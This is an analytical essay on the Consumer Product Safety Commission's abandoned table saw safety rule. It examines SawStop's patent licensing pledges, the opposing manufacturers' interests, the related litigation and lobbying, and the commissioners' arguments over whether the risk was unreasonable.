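In the high-cost case, the most profitable fee is about $269, which would bring in $31 million a year, compared with $8 million to $12 million at the pledged rate. The freedom to abandon the pledge was therefore worth roughly $20 million to $90 million a year on bench saws alone. This assumes that nobody else could offer a working system and that neither Congress nor the courts would have intervened if SawStop charged nine to thirteen times what it had promised.

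Stanley Black & Decker objected to the pledged rate too. It wanted a royalty on the sensing and braking parts only, since SawStop had not invented the rest of the saw. By the staff's figures, SawStop would collect four to five times as much on a cabinet saw as on a bench saw for much the same device. In SawStop's defence, the Commission's estimated benefit is also 3.7 times as large for a cabinet saw, although that estimate is the least reliable of the three. Charging the royalty on parts alone would not have settled the amount, because eight percent of $74 in parts is about $6, and SawStop would have asked for a higher percentage.

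By 2023 the Commission no longer had a fee to work from, and wrote that it was "not able to estimate the royalty cost" of a licence. The pledge that staff had relied on in 2017 had lasted about two years. SawStop had a new owner, TTS, and in June 2019 its North American chief executive, Fabian Klopfer, told Commission staff that he would not draw up a licence structure while doing so looked like "a futile exercise". He wrote that any strategy would have to spread the technology without "unduly harming SawStop's interests".

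### Whether the Commission needed a binding promise

Private standards bodies often face the same difficulty. Before a standard exists, manufacturers can choose among technologies, and a patent owner can charge only for the advantage its invention has over the next best one. Once the standard requires the invention, the owner can charge for access to the whole market, which economists call hold-up. The usual safeguard is a FRAND commitment, the owner's promise to license every applicant on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In March 2017 Stanley Black & Decker's lawyers told the commissioners that SawStop had to make this commitment. They also wanted SawStop to give up seeking injunctions against any company willing to pay a rate set by a court.

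Adler thought this unnecessary. He argued that the Commission had no legal power to impose such a commitment, and that the statute already required it to consider the effect on prices and competition, which staff had done. FRAND terms are negotiated, so the agency would have had to oversee years of disputes, and he suspected that the lawyers wanted the delay. His main reason was that the Commission already knew the exact fee. Replacing it with terms not yet negotiated would have left the cost-benefit analysis without a figure for the fee.

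He acknowledged that the integrity of the analysis depended on SawStop keeping its word, and wrote that whether to seek a firmer commitment was "an open question". He also expected SawStop to release bench saws at around $300 very soon. In 2023, its cheapest saw cost $900.

Feldman saw the missing commitment as a reason not to publish the 2023 proposal. In a statement attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), he complained that the agency didn't know the status of most of the patents, who else might hold relevant ones, or on what terms anyone would license them. He said the agency risked creating a monopoly "because it shrugged its shoulders at the possibility". In a letter to Gass and TTS, he interpreted Klopfer's emails as a sign that the company would try to exploit monopoly power.

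Commissioner Richard Trumka, who supported the proposal, called the patent issue a red herring. He argued that the cost estimates already assumed companies would struggle to get licences, and that several companies might already have what they needed. Bosch, Hitachi, Stanley Black & Decker and Techtronic had developed an AIM system in a joint venture, and he wrote to ask them about it. His second argument is weak, because a company can't legally sell even its own technology if it infringes someone else's patent. Bosch had already run into this problem.

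Adler's best reason no longer applied by 2019, and after that there was a strong case for asking SawStop for something firmer. But Feldman's conclusion doesn't follow from the economics either. On the Commission's main assumptions, the buyer of a bench saw would come out more than $2,300 ahead even with the $498 fee, so an unknown royalty could not have overturned the result. It could have if the modular guard works, because the benefit is then only about $850, and a $498 fee on top of the other costs would take nearly all of it. Staff could have published this calculation for a range of fees, which would have addressed Adler's worry about losing the number.

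Feldman had a stronger case on competition, which the statute treats as a separate matter. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) predicted that most, if not all, small manufacturers would leave the market.

### One patent of many

Feldman had asked SawStop whether it would free its essential patents or license them on FRAND terms. According to the Power Tool Institute, the company replied that it did "not know" whether any of them were essential and that it was considering what to do about one patent. On 28 February 2024, the day of a Commission hearing, SawStop (2024) announced that it would dedicate patent 9,724,840 to the public. Chief executive Matt Howard said opponents had identified this patent as their key obstacle. HBSDealer's *Drama over table-saw safety* reports that Trumka wrote that he had "never witnessed such generosity from a manufacturer".

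The pledge was worth something. A public dedication is better for competitors than a FRAND licence, because it costs them nothing and leaves nothing to negotiate. Its limits were in the conditions:

- It covered a single patent. SawStop said nothing about licensing the rest.
- SawStop would give the patent up only on the date the rule took effect. The Commission had proposed three years' notice so that manufacturers could redesign their saws, and for those three years the patent would have remained in force. Building a prototype can itself infringe a patent.
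- The rule had to require AIM "on all table saws". A narrower rule, such as one that exempted bench saws, might not have counted.

Some trade coverage made the concession look bigger than it was. Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public* quoted the Commission's economists as saying that most firms would have to license "[840 patent]" from SawStop. The magazine had inserted the bracketed words, and the economists had written about licensing AIM technology in general, from any company that had patented it.

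The pledge's condition was never met, because the Commission dropped the rule. The pledge also didn't help manufacturers that wanted a licence without a mandate. Grizzly's chief executive had asked for one again in August 2023, six months before the pledge, and the head of SawStop had answered, "I don't see a licensing agreement in our near future." The Power Tool Institute cites two more unnamed manufacturers whose negotiations failed. One complained of royalties higher than SawStop had originally sought, and the other said it had closed a factory in Canada because of SawStop.

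In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder, whose system the Commission had cited as evidence that alternatives existed. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) contrasts the suit with Howard's February testimony. Asked then about licensing the company's other patents, three of which were later involved in the suit, Howard said he knew of none that could hinder competitors. He added, "We are not a gatekeeper," and when pressed said the topic was moot.

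SawStop's claim that Felder's saw infringed three patents is hard to reconcile with its statement that it knew of no other patent likely to block a rival, though Howard may have learned of the problem after the hearing. A complaint doesn't establish infringement, and a company may enforce its patents while hoping that others will find a way around them. Even so, the suit showed that releasing the 840 patent alone would not have removed the patent obstacles to the Commission's favourite alternative.

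### Who paid for lobbying

Howard also told HBSDealer that SawStop had "never spent a single dollar" on lobbying and had not asked for or started the dispute then under way. The second claim is hard to accept because the rulemaking began with a petition from Gass and his partners, whom CPSC describes as associated with SawStop and its parent company. But Howard ran the company for a later owner and may have meant only the events of 2023 and 2024.

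Federal disclosures are consistent with the first statement but can't confirm it. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers only paid lobbying above certain thresholds of time and money, so a founder's trip to Washington with four injured woodworkers, like the one in 2011, can go unrecorded. If SawStop paid for that trip, Howard's claim is true only in a narrow legal sense. Polk's *Lobbying Report* (2024) records paid work in early 2024 on table saw mandates "and related patent issues". Its other subjects include tariffs, foreign trade zones and tax incentives for battery-powered machinery, which suggest that the client was a large manufacturer, and nothing in the list points to SawStop.

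Congress.wiki's *Power Tool Institute Inc* shows that the Institute, which opposed the mandate, reported about $50,000 in lobbying across four filings, which also covered battery safety and the right to repair. These sums are small for a rule worth tens of millions of dollars a year to one side. Both sides did most of their persuading through petitions, technical comments and hearings, so the lobbying reports are a poor measure of their efforts.

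### Commitments that would have removed the conflict

SawStop could have made its 2003 pledge binding. To protect competitors, the commitment would have needed to:

- cover any patent that proved necessary to comply, so that nobody had to agree on a list beforehand
- start when the Commission published the final rule, so that manufacturers could build and test prototypes legally
- cap the total fee at 8 percent of the wholesale price
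- bind anyone who later bought the patents
- rule out injunctions against companies that paid, and let those companies enforce the promise in court.

Stanley Black & Decker's 2024 comment asked for roughly the first and last of these. A commitment on such terms would have required little of SawStop beyond what it had already offered in 2003, apart from giving up the freedom to change its mind. It would also have tested the opponents by removing their best argument and leaving them to rely on the guard and the price of the device. Stanley wrote that a refusal would make "the truth about their motives" clear, but that goes too far, because Klopfer's emails are also consistent with a company that saw no point in negotiating licences for a rule that might never arrive.

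Even the full commitment would have left SawStop with royalties and a head start in design. Giving away every essential patent would have ended the royalties and let every competitor sell the feature that set SawStop's saws apart, so the company might have lost money under the mandate. If SawStop had still asked for the rule on those terms, its request would have been far better evidence that the rule was good.

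Gass sold SawStop and its patents to TTS. In a 2019 comment quoted in a woodworking forum thread, *Saw stop ( USA )*, he said he no longer had any ownership of either and pointed out that he was still arguing for safer saws. His support after the sale deserves more weight than his petition did, although the price TTS paid may have reflected the chance of a mandate, and he still had a reputation at stake. The conflict of interest passed to TTS along with the patents.

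The government could also have waited for the patents to expire. In April 2024 two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill to delay the rule because of SawStop's patents, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*. Under the Commission's main assumptions, each year of delay would have saved buyers $30 million to $35 million in fees and cost the public at least $1.11 billion in net benefits. If the modular guard works and AIM is expensive, a year's delay would have cost about $9 million, and waiting would have been better for everyone except SawStop.

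## What the opposing manufacturers stood to lose

The manufacturers who fought the mandate also had money at stake. They spoke mainly through the Power Tool Institute, whose members sold about 85 percent of American table saws in 2011. The Institute now has nine member companies, five of which make table saws. Its list of members' brands includes Festool, whose parent company has owned SawStop since 2017, so the Institute was campaigning against a rule that would have enriched that parent company.

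### The Institute's case

The Institute argued that if no saw could pass the test without using SawStop's patents, the rule would in effect be a design requirement, which the Commission has no power to impose. The Institute also argued that SawStop could then charge whatever it wanted for a license or refuse to grant one. In a letter to the Commission's chairman, the Power Tool Institute (2006) added that Gass wanted to put the device on routers, band saws and even sewing machines, and would keep seeking more mandates.

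The Commission's own figures support the Institute's argument about price. The Institute put the median price of a bench saw at about $250, and the Commission expected prices to rise by as much as $285 to $700. Even at the lower figure, the typical buyer would have paid more than twice as much. The Institute said this came close to banning the cheap portable saw, and complained that the Commission had not considered whether the rule met the legal requirements for a ban. The Institute also expected some people to go back to turning a hand-held circular saw upside down, a dangerous substitute for a bench saw. It said accidents from this practice fell in the 1980s as cheap bench saws spread, but gave no figures.

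The Institute also argued that the modular guard had made a mandate unnecessary. Based on its own accident surveys, it credits the guard with a 3.5-fold reduction in risk. By the same arithmetic that Pittle applied to the Commission's special study, a reduction that large should have cut national injuries by about 40 percent by 2017. Yet the Institute attributes a fall of only 9.3 percent between 2002–2006 and 2016–2021 to the guard, so its two figures are hard to reconcile.

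Finally, the Institute said that anyone who wanted a saw with AIM could already buy one. In 2006 Gass was planning a contractor saw at a premium of $200 to $400, and the Institute wanted customers to decide whether the protection was worth that much. This argument is reasonable for a hobbyist who buys a saw for his own garage, but much weaker for employees and students, who use saws that somebody else chose.

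Some of the Institute's data deserve as much suspicion as SawStop's. In the 2006 letter, the Institute tried to show that AIM makes people careless by comparing Gass's report of 50 blade contacts on 2,000 SawStop saws, or one for every 40 saws, with about 30,000 blade injuries a year on nearly 10 million ordinary saws, or one for every 333. But a SawStop owner who nicks a finger has a ruined cartridge and a reason to call the company, while the national figure covers only injuries treated in emergency departments. SawStop also sold only a large cabinet saw at the time, and its owners probably used it for many more hours than people use the average saw. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that AIM makes people careless, although it doesn't rule that out.

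The Institute's members, who make more than half of the bench saws on the market, later reported 25 blade-contact injuries on those saws over six years. The Institute scaled this up to 74 documented injuries for the whole country, but the Commission estimated that nearly 30,000 people needed medical treatment for bench saw injuries in 2017 alone. Most people who cut themselves on a saw presumably never tell the manufacturer.

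### Royalties, redesign and lawsuits

Under the mandate, the Institute's members would have paid most of the licence fees, which would have gone to a competitor. If members kept 85 percent of the market for every type of saw, they would have paid about $26 million to $30 million of the projected $30 million to $35 million a year. They would also have had to redesign their saws, which the Institute estimated would cost each manufacturer $2 million to $10 million.

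In its 2006 letter, the Institute called a royalty of 8 percent of the wholesale price "exorbitantly high" and said Gass had insisted on it from the beginning. It also complained that he refused to compensate manufacturers if the device failed and wanted to own any improvements they made to it. Those two terms would be serious obstacles in any licence negotiation, but the complaint about the rate does not fit the one licence that a manufacturer signed. According to Salon, Ryobi sent SawStop a signed agreement in January 2002 with a royalty of 3 percent, which could rise as high as 8 percent if the technology spread widely. Gass returned it to have a small error corrected and never got it back. Ryobi's former general counsel later testified that SawStop had been asking too much, while a lawyer defending the company told a jury that Ryobi had been busy with an acquisition and lost interest.

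The manufacturers also worried about lawsuits. For decades they had defended injury claims by arguing that everybody knows a spinning blade is dangerous and that the victim must have been careless. A device that could prevent the injury weakened that defence. In April 2002 a Bosch memo warned that "competitive technology" would create "a new and significant liability concern". Minutes of the Institute's product liability committee recorded that the companies' exposure had already increased when SawStop appeared at the woodworking fair. These documents are better evidence of motive than Gass's accusations, because the companies and their trade association wrote them for internal use.

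### Osorio v. One World Technologies

On 19 April 2005, Carlos Osorio, who installed hardwood floors near Boston, was ripping wood on a Ryobi bench saw that his employer had bought for $179. His left hand slid into the blade. Salon reports that he had five operations and more than $384,000 in medical bills. He was not using the blade guard, and Ryobi said he had also removed the fence that guides the wood. Osorio sued, and in 2010 a jury awarded him $1.5 million.

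Torruella (2011), in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*, set out why a federal appeals court, the First Circuit, upheld the verdict. Massachusetts law does not require a product to be free of risk, but the design must not create an unreasonable risk. To decide whether it does, jurors weigh five factors:

- how grave the danger is
- how likely it is to occur
- whether a safer design is mechanically feasible
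- what the safer design would cost
- what drawbacks it would have for the product and the consumer.

SawStop gave Osorio's lawyers evidence about the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. Gass testified as an expert witness that his system would add less than $150 to the price of a saw. Under cross-examination he acknowledged that wet or pressure-treated wood could trigger the brake, and the two sides disputed whether a small saw could absorb the force of stopping the blade. The jury also heard testimony that Ryobi was developing flesh-detection technology with its competitors, which made it harder for the company to dismiss the idea as impractical.

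Ryobi argued on appeal that the proposed design would turn a light, cheap saw into a heavy, expensive one. It said the verdict condemned a whole class of products, which amounted to categorical liability, a theory courts have traditionally rejected. In an earlier case, the First Circuit had refused to hold a cigarette manufacturer liable when the plaintiff did not argue that the cigarettes could have been made safer. The court replied that Osorio had offered a safer design, and that both sides had argued about it at length before the jury. An extra $150 would raise the price of a $179 saw by 84 percent, but cost was only one factor, and Osorio did not have to prove that the device was worth its price.

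The jury put 35 percent of the fault on Osorio. This did not reduce his award, because the jury also found that Ryobi had breached its implied warranty, the legal promise that a product is fit for ordinary use.

*Osorio* is weak evidence that every saw should have AIM. The appeals court decided only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, and other juries did not reach it. Injured users had filed about 150 such suits by 2013, and about 70 had settled. Only two besides Osorio's had gone to trial. One ended in a hung jury and was then settled. In the other, a Chicago jury found for Ryobi, whose lawyers had accused Gass and the plaintiffs' attorneys of conspiring to drain money from the industry.

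Gass did have a stake in these cases. Law360's *An Unreasonable Example Of Reasonable Alternative Design* (2011) asked whether an inventor can create a market for his product through expert testimony. In 2004, Gass told *The Oregonian*, a Portland newspaper, that lawyers had approached him about product liability suits. The newspaper noted that such suits could ultimately force companies to license his technology. Enough verdicts like Osorio's could have had much the same effect as a mandate.

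If each of the 150 suits had ended in a $1.5 million award, the total would have been $225 million, about seven years of the projected royalties. The real total was probably well below that, but it was still large enough to matter to the manufacturers.

It is less clear whether the risk of lawsuits should have led the manufacturers to support or oppose the mandate. A rule would have reduced injuries on new saws, and therefore future lawsuits. But millions of older saws without AIM would have remained in use, and plaintiffs injured by them could have cited the rule as official support for the claim that AIM was practical. After *Osorio*, a manufacturer had some reason to want a rule that imposed the same costs on its competitors, but the Institute's continued opposition suggests that its members thought the other costs outweighed this benefit.

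### The joint venture

The saw manufacturers discussed SawStop at the Institute's annual meeting in October 2001. According to *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (Agee and Wynn, 2018), the members voted to pool their test data and work together on a finger-sensing device to rival Gass's. On 1 December 2003, the Justice Department published a notice of their joint venture, which would develop skin sensing, blade brakes and guards, and share the resulting intellectual property. David Peot, a former Ryobi executive, testified that in 30 or 35 years of working with the Institute, he had never seen its members, who were fierce competitors, propose to develop something together.

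The venture ended in 2009. Its members said they had a better system than SawStop's, with no brake to damage the blade. The Institute says the system reacts faster, reduces injuries further and costs less to reset. By 2013 no manufacturer had put the system in a saw. The manufacturers blamed SawStop's patents, while SawStop called the venture a "smokescreen" meant to keep the Commission from intervening.

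The import ban on Bosch's saw later showed that the manufacturers had good reason to fear the patents. But the venture weakens part of their case. If it produced a better device, as the Institute says, the technology can work, and the remaining objections are about patents and price.

### The boycott claim

In February 2014 SawStop sued nearly two dozen manufacturers and affiliated companies under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, alleging three conspiracies.

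| Alleged conspiracy | What SawStop said happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boycott | Manufacturers agreed in 2001 not to license its device or otherwise adopt AIM | Appeals court revived the claim in 2015, then ruled in 2018 that it came too late |
| Rejected standard | Manufacturers voted as a bloc against its proposal to UL | Appeals court upheld dismissal in 2015 |
| Contrived standards | Manufacturers had UL adopt guard rules that added costs for SawStop and served no good purpose | Appeals court upheld dismissal in 2015 |

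According to the complaint, the manufacturers at the 2001 meeting feared that if one company adopted the device, the others would be more exposed in court. They therefore agreed that either all of them would take a licence or none would, and decided that none would. The complaint also alleged that companies already negotiating with SawStop then found excuses to stop, and that the participants agreed not to leave a paper trail.

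A trial judge dismissed the whole complaint in 2014. *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (Agee, Wynn and Wilkinson, 2015), a Fourth Circuit decision, revived the boycott claim against some of the companies by two votes to one. When deciding whether to dismiss a complaint, a court must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask only whether they make an unlawful agreement plausible. The majority thought they did, because SawStop had alleged a specific meeting, participants, vote and motive, but it said it was not endorsing the merits of the case. Wilkinson dissented because he thought each manufacturer could easily have decided on its own to reject an expensive and unproven technology.

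Fear of lawsuits could explain the refusals whether or not the manufacturers had an agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first manufacturer to sell a saw with AIM would earn an extra $5 million a year. Its success would also help people injured on older saws win in court, which would cost every manufacturer $10 million a year. The first company would lose $5 million a year overall, so it would refuse on its own. If the extra claims cost each company only $3 million, the first company would gain $2 million while each rival lost $3 million, and the rivals would need an agreement to stop it.

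The timing of the refusals is also ambiguous. Ryobi and Emerson broke off advanced negotiations after the October 2001 meeting, which fits SawStop's account. But S-B Power Tool had ended its talks in September, before the alleged agreement.

No court ever decided whether there had been a boycott. Law360's *SD3, LLC et al v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc. et al* reports that Hitachi and Makita each agreed with SawStop in April 2016 to end their litigation. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear the remaining companies' petition in *Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc. v. SD3, LLC* (2016). The trial judge then ruled that SawStop had missed the four-year deadline to sue, and the Fourth Circuit agreed in 2018. SawStop had suffered its injury in 2002, and the court held that it knew enough to sue by December 2003, when the notice of the joint venture appeared.

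Gass's own statements helped defeat the case. He had accused the manufacturers of collusion in a newspaper in 2004, consulted a law firm about an antitrust suit in 2006 and repeated the accusation under oath in 2008. The court criticized SawStop for raising the alarm without suing at the time.

The court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to SawStop, so its 2018 opinion sometimes refers to collusion as though it were a fact. The Institute told the Commission in 2006 that each manufacturer evaluated the device independently. Its website now says, correctly, that the defendants won the case, but they won because SawStop missed the deadline to sue.

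### Lobbying

The Institute paid the Washington lobbyist Ed Krenik $775,000 between 2007 and May 2011 for work on table saws and other matters, according to Roll Call, compared with the roughly $50,000 in its four later filings. The disclosures don't show how much of the money was for work on table saws.

Gass hired his own lobbyist in March 2011, who had charged him $20,000 by May. SawStop also lobbied in 2012 for a California bill that would have required AIM on all new table saws sold in the state. The bill failed, and the Institute says there was concern that it would benefit a single company. So Matt Howard was wrong when he denied in 2024 that SawStop had ever paid for lobbying, unless he meant only the period under its new owner. The Institute's $775,000 is almost 40 times Gass's $20,000, but it covers more than four years rather than about two months.

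### Voting on the voluntary standard

Manufacturers could also resist a mandate through UL's voluntary standard. In December 2002, four months before the petition to the Commission, Gass asked UL to require AIM on all table saws. UL referred the proposal to the technical panel that sets its standards for electric tools, where it failed. The panel later adopted the riving knife and the modular guard. It voted down AIM requirements in 2015 and again in 2016, despite support from Commission staff.

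SawStop's lawsuit alleged that the manufacturers controlled the panel through their employees and friendly consultants. The Fourth Circuit found nothing unlawful in what SawStop described. Companies may propose standards, argue for them and vote in their own interest. Courts usually require evidence of misconduct such as lies, bribes or a packed panel. In *Allied Tube*, a company filled a standards panel with paid supporters, who then banned a competing product. SawStop did not allege that anyone had broken UL's procedures, and it could still sell its saws with UL's approval. The court thought SawStop was mainly complaining that it could not use the standard to impose its product on everyone else.

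That reasoning answers the antitrust question, but a lawful standard can still be captured by industry. The court considered whether the panel had shut SawStop out of the market without considering the Commission's duty to defer to an adequate voluntary standard. Because of that duty, a vote against AIM could help protect manufacturers from a federal mandate, and some of the voters worked for the companies that would have had to pay for one.

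The Institute replies that the panel follows American National Standards Institute rules requiring openness, balance, consensus and due process, and that SawStop and the Commission both take part. It adds that experts from 22 countries considered requiring AIM in an international table saw standard, published in 2014, and decided against it. SawStop alleged that the manufacturers controlled the international body too.

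The best defence of the panel's votes concerns SawStop's patents. UL's policy requires the owner of any patent essential to a standard to commit to licensing it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. SawStop had refused to tell UL which of its patent claims were essential, so even a panel member with no financial interest in selling saws had a reason to vote against the proposed requirement.

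The ballots therefore don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The manufacturers had a motive and voted, but a critic would also have to show that an AIM requirement was in the public interest and that the panel would have adopted it without the manufacturers' influence. A breakdown of the votes would help with the second point. If most members with no stake in table saws voted for AIM and the manufacturers blocked it, the case for capture would be much stronger.

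The ballots did not stop the Commission from proposing a mandate of its own in 2017, the year after the second vote.

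## Why the agency proposed the rule twice and then withdrew it

In April 2017 the commissioners voted three to two to propose the rule. Adler and Joseph Mohorovic took opposite sides but agreed on most of the facts, including that table saws maim thousands of people a year and that AIM would greatly reduce the harm. They disagreed about whether the government should require a protection that people can already buy but mostly don't.

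*Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic on the Commission's Proposed Mandatory Rule* (2017) explains that Mohorovic voted no because the safer saw was already on sale. He argued that buyers knew about the danger and could pay to reduce it, but had chosen not to. Adler thought that few buyers had made an informed choice and that other people paid for much of the damage.

### Whether an obvious risk can be unreasonable

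Mohorovic borrowed a test from David Pittle, one of the first commissioners and later a campaigner for the rule. Under the test, a risk is reasonable if seven conditions hold.

| The consumer... | Mohorovic's answer for table saws |
|---|---|
| knows the product carries a risk | A fast-spinning blade is among the most obvious hazards on sale |
| knows how likely an injury is | Touching the blade makes injury certain, and woodworkers know that any cut can kick back |
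| knows how severe it could be | Anyone can see what a blade that cuts wood would do to a hand |
| has been told how to cope with it | Saws come with instructions, warnings and a guard |
| cannot get the same benefit more safely at the same or lower cost | AIM would more than double the price of the cheapest saws, to $300 or more |
| would not pay extra to reduce the danger | Two companies sold saws with AIM, and few people bought them |
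| accepts the risk voluntarily | This follows from the other six |

His answer on likelihood is the weakest. The Commission's later figures imply about four emergency visits for every 100 bench saws over ten years, but a buyer who knows exactly how a blade can injure a finger could still guess that the rate is one in 100 or one in 10,000.

Adler had no direct evidence on this either. He relied on staff, who said that many people don't understand how kickback can pull a hand into the blade, and that fatigue or distraction can lead even a careful user to get hurt. The point about fatigue doesn't show that buyers lack knowledge, because someone can know that he will be tired some evenings and buy the cheap saw anyway. A survey asking owners to estimate their chance of injury would have helped settle the matter, but neither commissioner cited one.

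Adler also argued that if a risk became reasonable once consumers knew about it, a manufacturer could always print a warning instead of making a safer product. This is a good objection to the simple claim that informed consumers should decide for themselves, but a weaker one to Pittle's full test, which a risk fails when a safer design costs no more.

His better argument was that a reasonable risk can become unreasonable once engineers find a way to reduce it. People once accepted cars without seat belts and refrigerators that a trapped child could not open from inside. By this reasoning, the dispute depends less on how obvious the saw blade's danger is than on the price of AIM.

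### What the two court rulings decided

Mohorovic also relied on the passage in *Aqua Slide* about consumers who have accurate information. Roney (1978), the judge who wrote the opinion, supported that passage partly by citing a speech by Pittle. The legal treatise Roney cited is also Mohorovic's source for the seven-part test, so Mohorovic's two authorities overlap. Adler reports that Pittle "vigorously disputes" Mohorovic's reading.

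The passage did not decide the case. The Commission had ordered warning signs on swimming pool slides because adults who slid in head first could hit the bottom and be paralysed. Roney accepted that the danger was greater than an inexperienced slider would expect, but he struck down the requirement because the Commission had not tested whether people would heed the signs and had released its economic data only after the public comment period had closed.

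He also thought that a standard would probably be lawful if it actually reduced the danger without making slides much less available or useful. He thought this even though the Commission had found only 11 cases of paralysis in six years on more than 350,000 slides, or about one a year for every 190,000 slides. In 2017 there was roughly one emergency department visit for every 260 table saws in use. Paralysis is far worse than losing a finger, but it is hard to use *Aqua Slide* to argue that the risk from table saws is too small to regulate.

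In the lawn mower ruling that Adler cited in reply, *Southland Mower Company et al., Petitioners, v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Gee (1980) wrote that a fully informed choice to use a dangerous product can bear on whether the risk is reasonable. He gave the example of a sharp knife, which people reasonably prefer because a dull one is useless. A saw with AIM costs more and may be less portable, but it still cuts wood.

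Gee's ruling also bears on the Power Tool Institute's complaint that the table saw rule was really a design requirement. He held that a performance requirement may be "quite design restrictive in its practical import" and still be lawful. However, the mower manufacturers could choose between two existing mechanisms, while SawStop had just driven the only rival system from the American market.

A final table saw rule would have been open to challenge under either ruling. Gee struck out one requirement, a test for foot injuries at the mower's discharge chute, because only one of 36 foot injuries in a study had happened there while the operator held the handle. For table saws, the Commission could point to thousands of injuries and good laboratory tests. But a manufacturer could still have argued that staff had never explained the special study's finding on modular guards, and so did not know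 how much risk remained on new saws.

### Whether buyers had made a choice

Mohorovic argued that the market offered a choice, counting two sellers of AIM saws, but he also warned that the rule would create a monopoly because only one seller could avoid a patent dispute. The second count was more accurate, because the trade commission had banned imports of Bosch's saw three months earlier.

SawStop's bench saw then cost $1,300 to $1,400 and the typical bench saw about $250, so most buyers had declined to pay an extra $1,000 or more. That is weak evidence of whether they would have paid the $193 to $651 that the Commission later estimated AIM would add to the cost of a bench saw. Mohorovic hoped that the price might fall with time. But he noted that Gass would license the device only if the Commission required it on every saw, which left little prospect of price competition without a rule.

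By the Commission's figures even the $1,000 was money well spent, because AIM would avoid about $3,150 in injury costs over the life of a bench saw, most of which would fall on the owner. There are several possible reasons why people didn't buy it:

- They underestimated the risk, or thought themselves more careful than other people.
- They knew the risk but put a much lower value on pain than juries do.
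- They used the saw too little for the average figure to apply.
- They did not have $1,000.

Only the first is a mistake about risk, and sales figures alone can't show how common it was. Adler cited research showing that people underestimate dangers they feel they control. The studies he listed were about other risks, but the finding seems likely to apply to saws. He also recalled Ford's failed 1956 campaign advertising seat belts and padded dashboards. That failure shows that safety can sell badly, but it doesn't show that the buyers were misinformed.

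### Costs that fall on other people

Even an informed buyer may ignore injury costs that other people will pay. Adler estimated that others pay roughly $1 billion a year of the $4.06 billion total injury cost, through higher insurance premiums, unemployment insurance and taxes. This estimate is probably too high. Staff put all medical costs and lost work at about $1.2 billion, so others would have to pay five-sixths of that amount, even though injured people lose at least some of the wages themselves.

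If we accept his figure anyway, about a quarter of AIM's benefit goes to people other than the saw's owner. For a bench saw, that is about $780 of the $3,153, which is more than the low-end cost of $338 but less than the high-end cost of $1,210. If the modular guard works as well as the special study suggested, other people's share is about $210, less than either cost.

Costs to others alone could justify the rule only if AIM turned out to be cheap and the guard were much less effective than the study suggested. Otherwise, the case for the rule also depends on protecting buyers from their own decisions, which Mohorovic objected to.

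### Votes and comments

Mohorovic pointed out that 92 percent of the 1,600 comments on the 2011 notice opposed a mandatory rule. The commenters were not a representative sample, because people who already owned a saw and followed the issue had more reason to write than someone who would lose a finger ten years later. The comments are fair evidence that many woodworkers disliked the idea, but they don't show that those woodworkers knew the odds of injury.

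The commissioners split by party over the revised proposal in 2023. According to the CPSC's minutes, Democrats Alexander Hoehn-Saric (the chair), Richard Trumka and Mary Boyle voted for it, and Peter Feldman, a Republican, voted against it. Nobody offered an amendment. Feldman asked staff how they had checked SawStop's data and whether the draft followed new White House guidance on how rules affect competition.

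The Commission can compel companies to answer questions about patents and licences, but Trumka told those he wrote to that day that he was not using that power. The Commission should have used it, because the rule's effect on competition depended heavily on who could get a licence.

### Twenty-two years

| Stage | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Petition to the vote to grant it | 3.2 years | Public comment and staff study |
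| To the advance notice | 5.3 years | Lost quorum, changes of membership, first injury survey |
| To the first proposal | 5.6 years | UL's panel rejected AIM; the 2014–2015 injury study failed |
| To the revised proposal | 6.5 years | Special study, conflict over the guard, more testing |
| To the withdrawal | 1.9 years | Hearing, SawStop's patent offer, removal of three commissioners |

The lost quorum caused the first delay, but later delays had more to do with evidence and the voluntary standard. Adler says UL spent almost five years developing a test for AIM and seeking industry approval.

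Adler doubted that the repeated injury studies were necessary. Staff wanted separate estimates of costs and benefits for bench, contractor and cabinet saws, but he thought the statute did not require that much detail. He argued that if cabinet saws injured more people, it was because people used them more, not because each use was more dangerous. Staff had also found that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits in only one of their scenarios, in which a cabinet saw carried about 40 times the annual risk of a bench saw.

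Although he expected the 2017 special study to change nothing important, it produced the finding on modular guards that put most of the rule's projected benefit in doubt. The commissioners still told staff in 2019 to prepare a final rule. In 2023 staff brought them another proposal instead. The studies were slow and some were badly run, but the Commission needed to answer the question the last one raised, and it never did.

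Trumka blamed the agency's slowness for a million injuries and 65,000 amputations. A rule could not have prevented all of those, because nobody sold a saw with AIM in 2003, manufacturers would have needed time to redesign their products, and people would have kept using their old saws for years. Still, each year of delay put several hundred thousand more unprotected saws into use.

Congress contributed little to the delay. Carrier Management (2025) reports that lawmakers from both parties objected to the rule in 2024 because one manufacturer owned the technology. The petition was already 21 years old when two members introduced a bill to postpone the rule.

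### How the rule ended

In early May 2025 President Trump removed without cause the three commissioners who had voted for the 2023 proposal, Boyle, Trumka and Hoehn-Saric. A federal judge ordered their reinstatement, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order, according to Fox News. In July the Supreme Court allowed the removals while the case continued. InkFreeNews' *Supreme Court Lets Trump Remove Consumer Product Safety Regulators* (2025) reports that the majority gave no written explanation, that three justices dissented, and that only Feldman and another Republican, Douglas Dziak, remained on the Commission.

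The litigation was about the president's power over independent agencies, but it probably determined the outcome of the rulemaking, because Feldman had opposed the proposal and its supporters were gone. Those supporters, however, had not issued a final rule in the 18 months they were in office after the 2023 vote.

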